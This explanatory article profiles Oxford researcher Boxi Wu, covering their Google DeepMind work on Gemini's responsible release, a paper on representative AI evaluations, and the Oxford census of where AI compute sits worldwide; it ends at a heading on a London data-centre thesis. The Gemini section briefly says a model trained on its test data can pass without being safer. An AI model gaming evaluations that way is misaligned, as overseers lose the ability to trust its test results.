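# Boxi Wu's career and research on AI compute

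## Who is Boxi Wu, and how did they come to study AI compute?

Boxi Wu (pronounced "bor-shi", and printed on some work as Bóxī Wú or Boxi A. Wu) is a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a University of Oxford department that studies how digital technologies affect life, work and government. Wu, whose official profiles use "they", researches the politics of the chips used for artificial intelligence and the buildings that house them, including the disputes they provoke between states and between neighbours. Wu's OII biography says they investigate how the geopolitics of AI infrastructure shapes local political and cultural change. Wu came to the subject from industry, having worked in technology consulting, policy research and, most recently, AI ethics and safety at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

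### What "AI compute" means

AI compute is the chips and data centres that supply the computing power to build and run AI systems. Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first developed to draw images on screens but which also suit the arithmetic of AI models. A data centre is a building full of networked computers. AI systems use computing power for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for its users. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins write in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that a large model typically requires hundreds or even thousands of GPUs or similar chips, in data centres that draw megawatts of electricity. They cite an estimate that the computing power behind the leading models was doubling about every six months.

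The generation of the chips matters as well as their number. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market in GPU design, launched the V100 in 2017, the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2023, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues. The H100 was the most powerful of these for training when the team collected its data in October 2023, and Nvidia has released newer chips since.

Many AI developers rent this equipment through a public cloud, a service in which a company rents computing power on demand to many customers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues compare the word "public" here to its use in "public house"; it doesn't refer to the state. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead this market, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are the large Chinese providers. Each company divides its cloud into regions, which are clusters of connected data centres in one area, usually named after a nearby city. A customer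 who wants to use GPUs has to choose which region will host the work. Some regions offer the newest chips, some only older ones, and some none. Outside the public cloud, there are private clusters, which companies such as Meta build for their own use or rent out, and scientific supercomputers, which are mostly government-funded and mostly not designed for training AI.

One reason a social scientist might care where AI compute is located is compute governance, the idea of regulating AI by controlling or monitoring the hardware it needs. A building full of chips is harder to copy and easier to see than data or algorithms. But a state can enforce its rules far more easily on data centres inside its borders than on those abroad, so the location of AI compute roughly determines who could regulate AI this way. A related term is compute sovereignty, the degree to which a country controls the AI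 compute it depends on.

### Education and the doctorate

Wu took a BA in Political Science and International Relations at the University of Western Australia and then an MA in Urban Planning at the University of Melbourne. In hindsight, both degrees seem like good preparation for studying AI compute, which involves export controls and planning permission. Wu's institutional biographies don't explain why they moved from one field to the next, or why they left industry for research.

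Wu next took the OII's MSc in Social Science of the Internet part-time, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Introducing the 2024 MSc Thesis Prize Winners* (2025). The institute's course description spreads the part-time degree over two years, with one or two days a week in Oxford during term and the thesis at the end. A student on that schedule can hold a job. So although the biographies place the industry work "prior to returning to academia", the MSc may well have overlapped with paid work.

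Wu's thesis, which won an OII prize, was about a local dispute over a planned data centre in east London. Ana Valdivia, a lecturer in AI, government and policy, supervised it. She studies the environmental effects of AI supply chains, and combines computational methods with ethnography (research through long, close contact with people). When she announced the prize, Valdivia wrote that she was glad Wu was continuing their academic work at the OII.

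The work continued as a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD. Valdivia supervises it jointly with Victoria Nash, the OII's director, who studies internet regulation and children's experience of digital technology. Wu has a scholarship from the Grand Union Doctoral Training Partnership, a scheme of the Economic and Social Research Council, Britain's public funder of social science. The Dervorguilla Scholarship of Balliol College, Oxford, also funds the DPhil.

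The choice of supervisors and the topic both suggest that the doctorate grew more from the thesis than from the mapping research for which Wu is better known. *Boxi A. Wu*, a page on the conference-speaker site Sessionize, describes the research more fully than the official descriptions do. It says Wu studies how large geopolitical stories about AI take local form, and how people feel them close to home, through resistance to the infrastructure. Wu also co-convenes the Oxford Digital Ethnography Group and is co-editing a handbook on critical AI research for the publisher Edward Elgar.

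### The mapping project and the lab

Wu came to work on the world map of AI compute through another senior colleague, Vili Lehdonvirta. He is an economic sociologist and former software developer who joined the OII in 2013 and became a professor there in 2020. He became known for his research on online labour. From 2015 to 2021 he led a project on how digital platforms change labour markets, which produced an automated index of online work that the International Labour Organization later took over. His book *Cloud Empires* is about how digital platforms have taken on the functions of states. His work on platforms led him to study the hardware they run on.

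In March 2023, Lehdonvirta described the concern behind the new research in *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*. AI can strengthen a country's economy and its government's capacity, but the computing power needed to develop large models can be out of reach even for medium-sized states. The project that followed, funded by the German foundation Dieter Schwarz Stiftung, examined which companies own the largest cloud infrastructures, how these are spread around the world, and how governments are trying to change that.

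On its project page for *The political geography of AI infrastructure*, the Oxford Internet Institute put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at an estimated 70% of the global cloud infrastructure market. It also noted that Amazon housed one type of GPU server in just seven locations: Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Seoul, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Dublin. An AI researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo who wanted to train a model on those machines had to send the data to another country. Governments were finding it hard to finance public alternatives, and attempts to spread training across many smaller sites were at an early stage.

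Wu's title on the project was Researcher. The third member of the team, Zoe Hawkins, came from policy rather than academic research. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Zoe Jay Hawkins*, she had advised Australia's communications minister and worked on public policy at Amazon before taking an MSc at the institute. The three compiled a census of cloud regions, interviewed ten experts, and found that most countries host no public cloud AI compute. It is unclear from the biographies which parts of this work Wu did.

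Lehdonvirta has since brought this research together in the Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL), which spans Oxford and Aalto University in Finland. The European Research Council and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation funded it. Its main project, GEOCLOUD, tracks the reach of American and Chinese cloud companies. Aalto University's *Cloud empires* puts the European grant at €2.5 million over five years. In the same article, Lehdonvirta asks whether a country that has to buy sovereignty as a service is really sovereign.

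Wu's biographies describe them as a member of the Oxford Internet Institute's Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL), but the lab's own page lists Wu as a DPhil student under the heading "Researchers doing related work". Wu most likely held a research post on the earlier project and has had a looser affiliation since starting the doctorate.

Policy organisations have drawn on the same expertise. The Oxford Internet Institute lists current and past collaborations with six bodies:

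- the AI Policy Observatory of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that compares and advises on government policy
- the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry
- FES Future of Work, part of Germany's Friedrich Ebert foundation
- the Oxford Martin School
- the Centre for the Governance of AI
- Think20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20

*Boxi Wu*, a shorter profile from the Bennett School, Cambridge's school of public policy, says more specifically that Wu contributed to policy research on digital infrastructure for three of them, the OECD, AI Now and Think20. Hawkins's profile also mentions the team's research for the OECD. It is less clear what Wu did for the other three organisations, or when.

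### Dates

Few of the dates in this career appear outright in any source. The table separates those that do from those that follow by inference.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | BA in Western Australia, MA in Melbourne | The biographies give no years |
| Unknown | Technology consulting, policy research, Google DeepMind | The biographies give the order only in part, and no years |
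| About October 2022 | Part-time MSc begins | Inferred from the length of the course |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | OII mapping project runs | Stated by the Oxford Internet Institute for the project, not for Wu's post |
| By the end of 2023 | Wu at work with Lehdonvirta and Hawkins | Inferred from the team's publications |
| 2024 | Lehdonvirta's lab begins | Stated by the Oxford Internet Institute |
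| About summer 2024 | MSc ends | Inferred from the length of the course |
| 2024 | DPhil begins | Year stated by the funder; an autumn start is inferred |
| 11 April 2025 | OII announces the thesis prize | Stated by the Oxford Internet Institute |
| July 2025 | Lehdonvirta's Oxford professorship ends | Stated in his OII profile |

The year Wu started the doctorate comes from one source, the Grand Union DTP's *Boxi Wu*, which lists them in the 2024 cohort for Digital Social Science. The Oxford academic year starts in October, so Wu probably began that month. The MSc dates are estimated by counting back from the doctorate. The part-time course lasts 22 months, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *MSc in Social Science of the Internet*. If it was the same length a few years ago, a student who finished in time to start a doctorate in autumn 2024 would have begun in about October 2022.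 Hawkins took the full-time version from September 2022 to September 2023, which would have coincided with Wu's first year, so the two may have met there.

Wu's start on the mapping project is harder to date. Lehdonvirta and colleagues took their census of cloud regions in October 2023 and list interviews from 18 October 2023 to 2 April 2024, though they write in the text that the interviews began in December. Wu might have joined after the data was collected, but the paper cites a 2023 work by the same three people, so Wu was very likely on the team before the end of that year. If the MSc dates are right, Wu was still a student then, and was studying AI compute across the whole world and in one London borough at about the same time.

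The 2024 paper lists an email address for Wu at Jesus College, Oxford. Every Oxford graduate student belongs to a college, and Wu's doctoral scholarship comes from Balliol, so Wu probably belonged to Jesus during the MSc and changed college when the DPhil began. The address alone is weak evidence of this, because Lehdonvirta is a fellow of Jesus and Wu's link with the college could conceivably have come through the project.

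There is a larger gap before Oxford. The biographies give no years for the two Australian degrees or any of the industry jobs, so it is unclear how long Wu worked before Oxford, and they don't name the consulting firms. They also don't give the month the DeepMind job ended, which would settle whether it overlapped with the MSc, the mapping project or both.

There is no sign that Wu has finished the doctorate or taken a new post. The Grand Union DTP describes Wu as a DPhil researcher, and the AI Now Institute describes them as a doctoral researcher. Neither profile is dated, so both may be out of date, but they are consistent with the usual length of an Oxford DPhil. The degree usually takes three or four years, so a student who began in autumn 2024 would not normally finish before the second half of 2027.

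## Are the Oxford researcher and the DeepMind co-author the same person?

Yes, the Boxi Wu who studies data centres at Oxford previously worked at Google DeepMind. According to Wu's profile at the Oxford Internet Institute, they worked in AI Ethics & Safety, specialised in the ethics of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and led the responsible release of the company's most advanced models, including the first Gemini AI models, which Google announced in December 2023. Google's technical report on those models, the Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), lists a Boxi Wu as a core contributor.

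### Why the match is convincing

A shared name would prove very little. Chinese names are written in English without their characters and usually without tone marks, so two people with different names in Chinese can appear to have the same name. Wu is also a common surname, and at least four other people on the Gemini list have it. The list includes hundreds of people from DeepMind, Google Research, the cloud business and other parts of Google, and doesn't give individual affiliations. Based on the list alone, the Boxi Wu on it could be an ethics specialist in London or a hardware engineer in California.

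The three biographies also count as only one source, because they probably all come from a text Wu wrote. The Grand Union DTP and the OECD's AI Policy Observatory describe the DeepMind job in almost the same words as the Oxford profile, including the slightly odd phrase "initially released Gemini models", and institutions usually ask people to supply their own biographies.

Together, though, the biography and the list are strong evidence. The biography makes a specific claim about one company and one family of models, and Google had already published a list that could have contradicted it. Google drew up that list in 2023, before Wu's doctorate began, so the two sources are independent. They could be about different people only if Google had two people called Boxi Wu who both did substantial work on the same models, or if Wu claimed a stranger's work on the websites of their own university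 and funder, and both are very unlikely.

A paper from the same year, *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks et al., 2023), strengthens the case. It lists Boxi Wu as the fourth of nine authors, with a DeepMind London affiliation and a company email address. It appeared in June 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and Wu's Oxford profile includes FAccT among the places where they have published. Three of the co-authors also worked on Gemini, Lisa Anne Hendricks and Maribeth Rauh as core contributors and William Isaac as a contributor. So the Boxi Wu who wrote about AI ethics at DeepMind shared colleagues with the Boxi Wu on the Gemini list.

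Another small clue is that Oxford's research archive added a copy of the paper in January 2025, when Wu was a doctoral student there. Universities mostly archive their own members' work, and Wu is an obvious candidate for the author with the Oxford link, though the archive's record doesn't identify that author.

### What "responsible release" involved

According to *Gemini*, the process began with impact assessments, in which Google set out the benefits and harms it expected from the models. The assessments drew on academic research, similar exercises at other companies, expert advice and unstructured attempts to find weak points. They covered factual accuracy, child safety, harmful content, cybersecurity, biological risks and the representation of different groups, and Google updated them as the models developed.

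From these assessments Google wrote "model policies", which set standards for the models on matters such as child safety, hate speech and harassment. The policies also helped the company judge whether a model was ready to launch. It then tested the models in three main ways:

- development evaluations, which the Gemini team used during training to improve the models
- assurance evaluations, which a group outside the development team ran at major milestones
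- external evaluations, which partners outside Google designed and ran to find what the company had missed

Google kept the test data for its assurance evaluations strictly separate from the training data and passed only general findings back to the developers, presumably because a model that has trained on the test can pass it without being any safer. The evaluations included tests for dangerous capabilities in biology, persuasion and cybersecurity. Specialist teams inside Google also attacked the models to look for new vulnerabilities, a practice known as red teaming.

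The last part was mitigation, or fixing the problems the tests had found. For harmful text, Google listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and suggestions of dangerous behaviour, and collected requests likely to produce them. Where the models responded badly, it created training examples with better answers, mostly by having a language model revise the original answers using instructions adapted from Google's content policies. Google reports that this fixed most of the harmful text it had identified in Gemini Pro, the middle-sized model, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness, but it gives no figure for this.

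Google compared the finished Gemini Pro with a version without the extra training on factual accuracy. With the training, the share of inaccurate answers on a set of factual questions fell from 7.9% to 3.4%. On questions with no valid answer, such as those based on a false premise, the finished model acknowledged the problem about 69% of the time, while the other version never did.

DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review group with members from several disciplines, gave feedback on all of this and set targets for some evaluations, including those on child safety.

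Google doesn't attribute any of these tasks to Wu or anyone else by name. It defines a lead as someone responsible for a sub-team throughout the project, a core contributor as someone who had a significant impact throughout, and a contributor as someone who was only partly involved. Wu is listed as a core contributor, and Jilin Chen as the lead for safety. Names within each role are in random order, so Wu's position among the core contributors has no significance.

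This is compatible with the biography, because Wu could have led the release process without leading a sub-team. The sub-teams with leads covered areas such as text, data, safety and product. None was called responsible release, and that work probably involved several of them. But the word "led" appears only in the biographies, and it could mean managing people, coordinating the reviews or something in between.

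### The paper on representative tests

The FAccT paper gives a better idea of the thinking Wu took part in at DeepMind, although with nine authors it is impossible to tell which ideas were Wu's. Bergman and colleagues ask what it means for the data used to test an AI system to be "representative". They focus on test data because its faults are hard to see. If a system works badly for a group of people who rarely appear in the test data, it still scores well and nobody notices the problem.

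The team reviewed 32 papers from the datasets track of NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, to see how researchers usually build such tests. They picked a random fifth of the accepted papers and added the winner of the track's best-paper award. About a third of the papers built on existing datasets, and almost as many collected data from the web. A quarter made claims about diversity, but only three papers explicitly addressed which groups of people to include.

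Large samples collected in this way tend to reflect whoever produces the most data. That is fine for an opinion poll, which is meant to mirror a population, but a test is meant to find failures. The paper gives the example of a system for detecting hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of posts in Portuguese would be mostly Brazilian, so it could reveal little about how the system performs in Angola or Mozambique. It might also miss differences in meaning, such as "bicha", which means a queue in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil.

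The paper instead proposes subject-domain representation. The people building a test first decide which groups the system has to work for and exactly what job it has to do. They then collect examples that cover the variety of that job within each group. The amount of data per group need not be equal or proportional to population. If Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful expressions as Brazil, a good test might need ten times as many examples from Portugal, despite its much smaller population. Giving extra weight to a few examples from a small group would not capture that variety, because it only repeats the same examples.

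The "subject" in the name is the person whose data the system processes, who is often not its user. A police officer might use a facial recognition system, but it can do the most harm to the people whose faces are in the database. Similarly, a doctor uses a system that reads X-rays, but its mistakes mostly hurt the patient. The authors think the technology industry pays too much attention to users.

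The paper discusses several limits to this approach. No dataset can represent everything. Some traits, such as sexual orientation, are hard or impossible to observe meaningfully, and recording others could endanger people. A community may also not want to be in the data.

The method is also harder to apply to a general-purpose model like Gemini, which people can use for almost anything, because it works best for a system with one clear job. The paper responds that developers who decline to choose a purpose have still made a choice, since even a general system will be better at some tasks, and for some people, than others. This seems right, and it is a good reason to make the choice openly, but it doesn't make it much easier to decide what a test of a general chatbot should cover.

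Wu's Oxford profile also mentions publications in *Big Data & Society*, *Philosophy & Technology* and other venues but doesn't name the papers. The FAccT paper is the clearest example of research from Wu's time at DeepMind.

### Credits that may belong to someone else

Some other credits under the name Boxi Wu are much less reliable. One is for Gemma 2, part of a family of smaller Google models that anyone can download. Mila's *Charline Le Lan*, the Montreal AI institute's publications page for a former member, lists Boxi Wu as an author of the Gemma 2 report. But the report itself, the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), gives the name as "Bo Wu". It lists contributors alphabetically by first name, and this one comes between Bilal Piot and Brandon Royal, so either spelling would fit.

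The mistake probably came from Mila or from a database it uses for its listings. The same page lists another Gemma contributor, Ju-yeong Ji, as "Junsong Ji", and two of its three copies of the list give Ting Yu's name as "Bing Yu". It also credits hundreds of people, including most of the Gemma 2 team, with an unrelated paper about breaking complex questions into simpler ones, most likely because a program processed the names in the paper's references as its authors. A program that links names to known authors could easily have matched Bo Wu to a Boxi Wu with many of the same colleagues.

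"Bo Wu" may be Boxi Wu, but there is no good evidence for it, and Wu's biographies mention Gemini but not Gemma. Gemma 2 doesn't belong on a list of Wu's work unless another version of its report gives the name as "Boxi Wu".

The Mila page also lists Boxi Wu as an author of the report on Gemini 1.5, the next version of Gemini. This credit is more plausible because Wu had worked on the previous version with many of the same people. But the page has too many errors to establish it, and the report's own contributor list would be much better evidence.

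A profile on LLMpeople, an online atlas of AI researchers, may contain a different kind of error. It describes a Boxi Wu who works on theorem-proving models at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and names DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as their work. The profile's only source is a link to a Google Scholar search for "Boxi Wu", which the site labels as official. The search returns results for anyone with that name, so it can't show that the DeepSeek researcher and the Oxford researcher are the same person. It is also poor evidence that anyone called Boxi Wu worked on the model. The author list of DeepSeek's paper would settle that question. Nothing in Wu's biographies suggests work on theorem proving or a connection to DeepSeek.

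There may also be a machine-learning researcher called Boxi Wu at Zhejiang University in China. If so, a technical machine-learning paper under that name could well be by that researcher. The printed affiliation, the co-authors and whether the subject fits the Oxford researcher's own account of their career can help show which Boxi Wu a new credit belongs to.

### When Wu worked at DeepMind

No public biography gives Wu's exact title at DeepMind or the job's start or end date. Wu was probably there by early 2023, because the FAccT paper was published on 12 June 2023 and reviews papers from a conference held in late 2022. Oxford's research archive lists the paper as accepted in April 2022, but this must be a mistake, since the conference papers it reviews had not yet been selected. That date is therefore not evidence that Wu was at DeepMind a year earlier.

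The Gemini credit suggests that the job continued through much of 2023, because Google reserved the core contributor role for people who had a significant impact throughout the project. It doesn't prove that Wu was still there when the models came out in December, since large contributor lists often include people who have already left.

Wu's part-time master's degree probably began in about October 2022. If so, they were studying at Oxford while working at DeepMind for at least part of 2023. It is less certain whether their DeepMind job overlapped with the Oxford mapping project. Wu was very likely on the project team by the end of 2023, so they either did both jobs for a time or moved from one to the other within a few months.

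## What did Wu and Lehdonvirta find about where AI compute is located?

Wu, Lehdonvirta and Zoe Hawkins found that in October 2023, only 30 countries hosted GPUs available to rent from the world's six leading cloud companies. The United States and China had almost half of the cloud regions that offered them, and nearly all of the newest chips were in the United States. The three have since written about who owns the data centres and whose chips are inside them. Wu is the second of three authors on the main paper and a related journal article, and the third on a later paper.

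### The 2023 census

For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to list all their cloud regions, and found 187 in 39 countries. For each region, they recorded whether a customer could rent any of five Nvidia chips: the V100, A100, H100, A800 and H800. Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800 to get around American limits on exports to China, but none of the six companies offered them in any region.

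The team interviewed five researchers, three people from large cloud companies and two from policy, all found through its own professional networks. The interviews helped the team check its method and identify possible reasons for the results, but ten interviews can't show which reasons are right.

Of the 187 regions, 101 offered GPUs. China had 27 of these, the United States had 22, and all the other countries together had 52. Most of the Chinese regions offered the older V100, and the United States had more regions with newer chips. The A100 was available in 18 American regions and nine Chinese ones. Only nine regions in the world offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

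The researchers also write that the United States was the only country with more A100 regions than V100 regions. This contradicts their table, in which Israel, Italy and Sweden each had one A100 region and no V100 regions. The discrepancy hardly affects the main result because these countries had only one region each.

### North, South and Desert

The paper sorts countries by the best chip they host. A country where customers can rent A100s or H100s, the chips most useful for training, is in the "Compute North". A country with only V100s, which may be too slow for training but can still run finished models, is in the "Compute South". A country with no public cloud GPUs is in the "Compute Desert".

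| Country | Cloud regions | With GPUs | With H100 | With A100 | With V100 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 17 | North |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | North |
| India | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | North |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | South |
| Switzerland | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | South |
| Norway | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Desert |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Desert |

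Brazil had more cloud regions than the Netherlands, but only one had GPUs, and those were V100s. Both Dutch GPU regions offered A100s, and one also had H100s. Norway had a cloud region without any GPUs, so it is in the same category as countries with no cloud regions.

By this rule, 17 countries were in the North, including the United States and China, 13 were in the South, and the rest were in the Desert. The categories did not depend on scale, so a single region with A100s put Sweden in the same category as the United States.

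Lehdonvirta told TIME that the names "Compute North" and "Compute South" are only an analogy with the Global North and Global South. The groupings mostly match, though the researchers mention two exceptions, India in the Compute North and Switzerland in the Compute South. China is arguably a third, because many people count it as part of the Global South.

India is also an exception, apparently the only one, to the paper's claim that the Desert contains all of the world's lower-middle-income and low-income countries. The World Bank, whose income groups are the usual source of these terms, classed India as lower-middle-income at the time. The researchers cite the International Monetary Fund instead, which may explain the mistake.

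Other measures show a similar gap between rich and poor countries. According to the World Bank, high-income countries hosted 86% of the world's top 500 high-performance computing systems and 97% of their combined capacity in June 2025.

### Why the chips are where they are

Export controls are part of the explanation. The United States forbids the export of A100s and H100s to China, but not V100s. Chinese companies bought some A100s before the rules took effect, but the H100 was restricted from its launch. One interviewee thought that any smuggled chips would end up in private clusters, since a cloud company that openly offered them could lose its remaining business with Nvidia.

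But export controls can't explain why countries such as Brazil and Switzerland had only older chips. One possible reason is that new technology takes time to spread. Nvidia's distribution networks are strongest in the United States, so new chips may arrive there first.

Another possibility is that the early American lead sustains itself. The first large group of companies and researchers training big models was in the United States, so cloud companies put their most powerful chips there. Developers elsewhere could usually train their models there with little loss of performance, so growing demand in, say, Brazil didn't require new chips in Brazil. Large clusters are also more useful for training than the same chips scattered around the world, and one interviewee said "you want a few super units".

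Companies have a reason, however, to keep some of the chips that run finished models near their users, because a voice assistant becomes annoying if each answer has to cross an ocean, and moving large amounts of data costs money. This would explain why V100s were spread more evenly than the newer chips. Some countries may also need local training because the law or politics makes it hard to send data abroad. The researchers suggest this as a reason for the relatively good chips in Japan, Britain and France, which all have substantial AI industries.

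The gap should shrink over time if chips are just slow to spread, but if economies of scale keep them together, it could last for decades, as similar gaps have in many other industries.

### What a government could do with them

Location matters to the researchers mainly because it affects compute governance. A government in the Compute North could require an audit of a model's algorithms and data before training begins on its territory. A government in the Compute South could decide which finished models may run on local machines, but would have less influence over how developers build them. In the Compute Desert, people who use AI through the cloud depend on machines under another country's laws. A rich Desert country could still use diplomacy or buy its own computers, but few such options are open to poor countries.

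Wu told TIME that where compute is located affects which countries shape "norms around what is good, safe, and beneficial AI". Wu also worried that countries in the Global South would come to rely on AI from the Global North without having a say in how it works.

The argument is stronger for the United States than for most of the Compute North. If developers can easily send their training work abroad, a small country that demands an audit may lose the business. A country has more leverage over services that need to be close to their users, so control over what runs locally may matter more than the paper suggests.

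### What the census leaves out

The most obvious weakness is that the team counted regions rather than chips, so a region with a handful of A100s counts the same as one with thousands. Cloud companies treat how many chips they have as highly confidential, and none of the interviewees could or would provide the numbers. The interviewees generally agreed that American regions were likely to have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so the researchers argue that better data would make the concentration look greater.

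They were probably right. The United States had about 22% of the GPU regions in the census, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy think tank, reports that the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. The two figures measure different things at different times, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

The researchers also excluded Google's own AI chips from the census for "logistical reasons", though they think these make up a significant fraction of all AI compute. They left out private clusters too, such as the one for which Meta said it was acquiring 340,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s. They argue that public clouds serve the widest range of users, including academics, and that much of the most advanced training happens at Google, Microsoft and Amazon or at their partners. This is a good reason to study public clouds,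 but a regulator worried about the most powerful models would also want to know about private clusters.

The word "Desert" can be misleading. A Desert country is one where none of the six companies rents out the Nvidia chips in the census, but it may still have plenty of computing power. Finland, for example, had no public cloud GPUs, yet it hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs.

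### Location and control

A data centre in one country often belongs to a company from another, and that company also has to obey its own government. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from an American company even if the data is stored abroad.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), Richardson, Yi and colleagues mainly criticise the 2024 paper for treating a data centre's location as proof of national control, as research on AI infrastructure often does. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value, which the team used as a rough measure of computing power. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of the value was 56%. These are rough estimates, because the team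 could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects.

The criticism is fair as far as the 2024 analysis goes. But Lehdonvirta and colleagues say at the end of that paper that they did not consider the nationality of cloud companies and that future research should. They had already posted a separate study of cloud companies' nationality.

They returned to the problem in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper dated 20 June 2025 that the UN's telecommunications agency cites in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In it, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu break compute sovereignty down into three levels:

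- how much AI compute is on a country's territory
- the nationality of the companies that own the data centres
- the nationality of the companies that supply the chips

An Amazon data centre in Frankfurt with Nvidia chips would be German only at the first level. If the German company Hetzner owned it, it would be German at the first two levels, but the chips would still be American.

For this paper the researchers added three European cloud providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, to the original six. The nine companies have about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the new census found 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had only chips for running finished models.

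Far fewer countries do well at the other two levels, company ownership and chip supply. In the census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI compute owned by a domestic company, though the researchers note that smaller local providers could add to this. According to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the Oxford data, only the United States and China had domestic chip suppliers, and American companies supply over 95% of the world's AI chips. The 95% figure probably refers to the regions in the census, which doesn't count individual chips.

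The researchers don't claim that every country should aim for all three levels. For example, attracting foreign data centres can make a country's supply of computing power more secure, but it doesn't address foreign ownership, and the data centres use local energy, water and land.

*The New York Times* reported the data in 2025, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted. American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. American companies had 63 of their regions abroad, and Chinese companies had 19. The article gives the number of countries as 32 instead of 33. It also overstates the result by implying that all of them have facilities for developing the most complex AI systems, when nine had no chips suitable for training.

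### Why some countries have American clouds and others Chinese ones

Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins posted their study of ownership in December 2023 as a working paper, *Cloud Empires' Physical Footprint*. They later revised and retitled it, and the *Review of International Political Economy* published the final version as *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025). The final version covers all kinds of cloud data centres, with or without AI chips.

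"Weaponised interdependence" is a theory about how states at the centre of a global network can use that position against others, by spying through the network or cutting off access to it. The researchers wanted to know why some countries depend more on American clouds and others on Chinese ones, and they considered three explanations: companies might simply follow trade, the United States and China might be pushing their own networks on other countries, or those countries might be choosing the side they trust.

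The last two both predict that allies of the United States will have more American data centres, but they differ on countries in conflict with China. If great powers use data centres to gain influence over their opponents, those countries might have more Chinese data centres. If governments are protecting themselves, those countries should have fewer.

The team counted availability zones, each of which is roughly one to three large data centres. The six companies had 526, of which 316 were in 37 places outside the United States and mainland China, with Hong Kong counted separately. American companies owned 219 of the 316 and Chinese companies owned 97. The researchers then used logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors affect the odds of an outcome. If *p* is the probability that a zone belongs to an American company, their model is:

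ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁(imports) + β₂(exports) + β₃(cooperation) + β₄(conflict)

The trade variables compare a country's trade with the United States to its trade with China. The cooperation variable is 1 for countries in NATO or formally designated as major American allies, −1 for Hong Kong and for members and observers of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and 0 for others. The conflict variable is 1 for countries that have been in a militarised dispute with the United States since 1990, −1 for those in a dispute with China, and 0 for others.

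A one-standard-deviation shift in imports towards the United States raised the odds of American ownership by 46%. The same shift in cooperation raised them by 35%, and a shift in conflict towards the United States lowered them by a third. Exports made no clear difference. Trade alone explained less of the variation than security alone, and the two together explained more than either.

Taiwan imports much more from China than from the United States, but all its large cloud data centres were American. Malaysia and Thailand also import far more from China, and their large cloud data centres were all Chinese.

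The researchers conclude that trade and host countries' choices explain the pattern better than pressure from the great powers. The result on conflict counts against the idea that China and the United States have succeeded in pushing data centres on their opponents. It is weaker evidence that host governments made the choice, because a company may also be reluctant to build in a country hostile to its own. The sample is also small, and when the team allowed for unexplained differences between countries, the estimates kept their direction but were no longer statistically significant.

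### Changes since 2023

The later census suggests that AI chips spread during 2024. The number of countries with chips suitable for training rose from 17 to 24, and the combined American and Chinese share of AI regions fell from 49% to 36%. The European Union went from 11 AI regions to 27, one more than the United States.

Some of this may come from the change in method, because the later census covers more companies and more types of chip. The extra companies can't account for much, because European providers ran only six of the 132 regions, but the extra chips might. Argentina, Chile and Peru all had V100s in 2023 but are missing from the later list, where Brazil is the only South American country. Either the cloud companies had withdrawn those chips or the researchers no longer counted them.

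Computing power itself has spread much less. The European Union was slightly ahead of the United States by region count, but the Carnegie Endowment estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana, built for the AI company Anthropic. Both explanations of the American lead may therefore be partly right, since good chips reach more countries over time while the largest clusters stay where they are.

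Some of the 2023 categories are probably out of date. The United Arab Emirates was in the Desert category then, with three cloud regions and no GPUs. But the NZ Herald article reports that in May 2025 President Trump signed deals to give the UAE and Saudi Arabia more access to American chips.

Wu, Lehdonvirta and Hawkins developed the census method further with two other co-authors in an OECD working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes the 2023 census as a pilot study. The OECD now collects the data automatically and has filled one of the original gaps by including Google's and Amazon's own chips, but it doesn't yet cover Huawei. It puts the A100 in its top tier and the V100 in its second, which is for chips suited to adapting and running models but not training them from scratch. Its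 data still don't show how many chips any region has.

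## What does Wu say about data centres and the people who live near them?

Wu argues that people who live near a planned data centre can use what they know about the place to challenge the promises that companies and governments make, and to influence what those promises become. Wu makes this argument most fully in a master's thesis, *Frictions in the Cloud*, about the proposed Havering Data Centre Campus in east London. While Wu's research with Lehdonvirta looked at data centres across the world, the thesis looks at one large building and the people who may have to live beside it.

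### The Havering thesis

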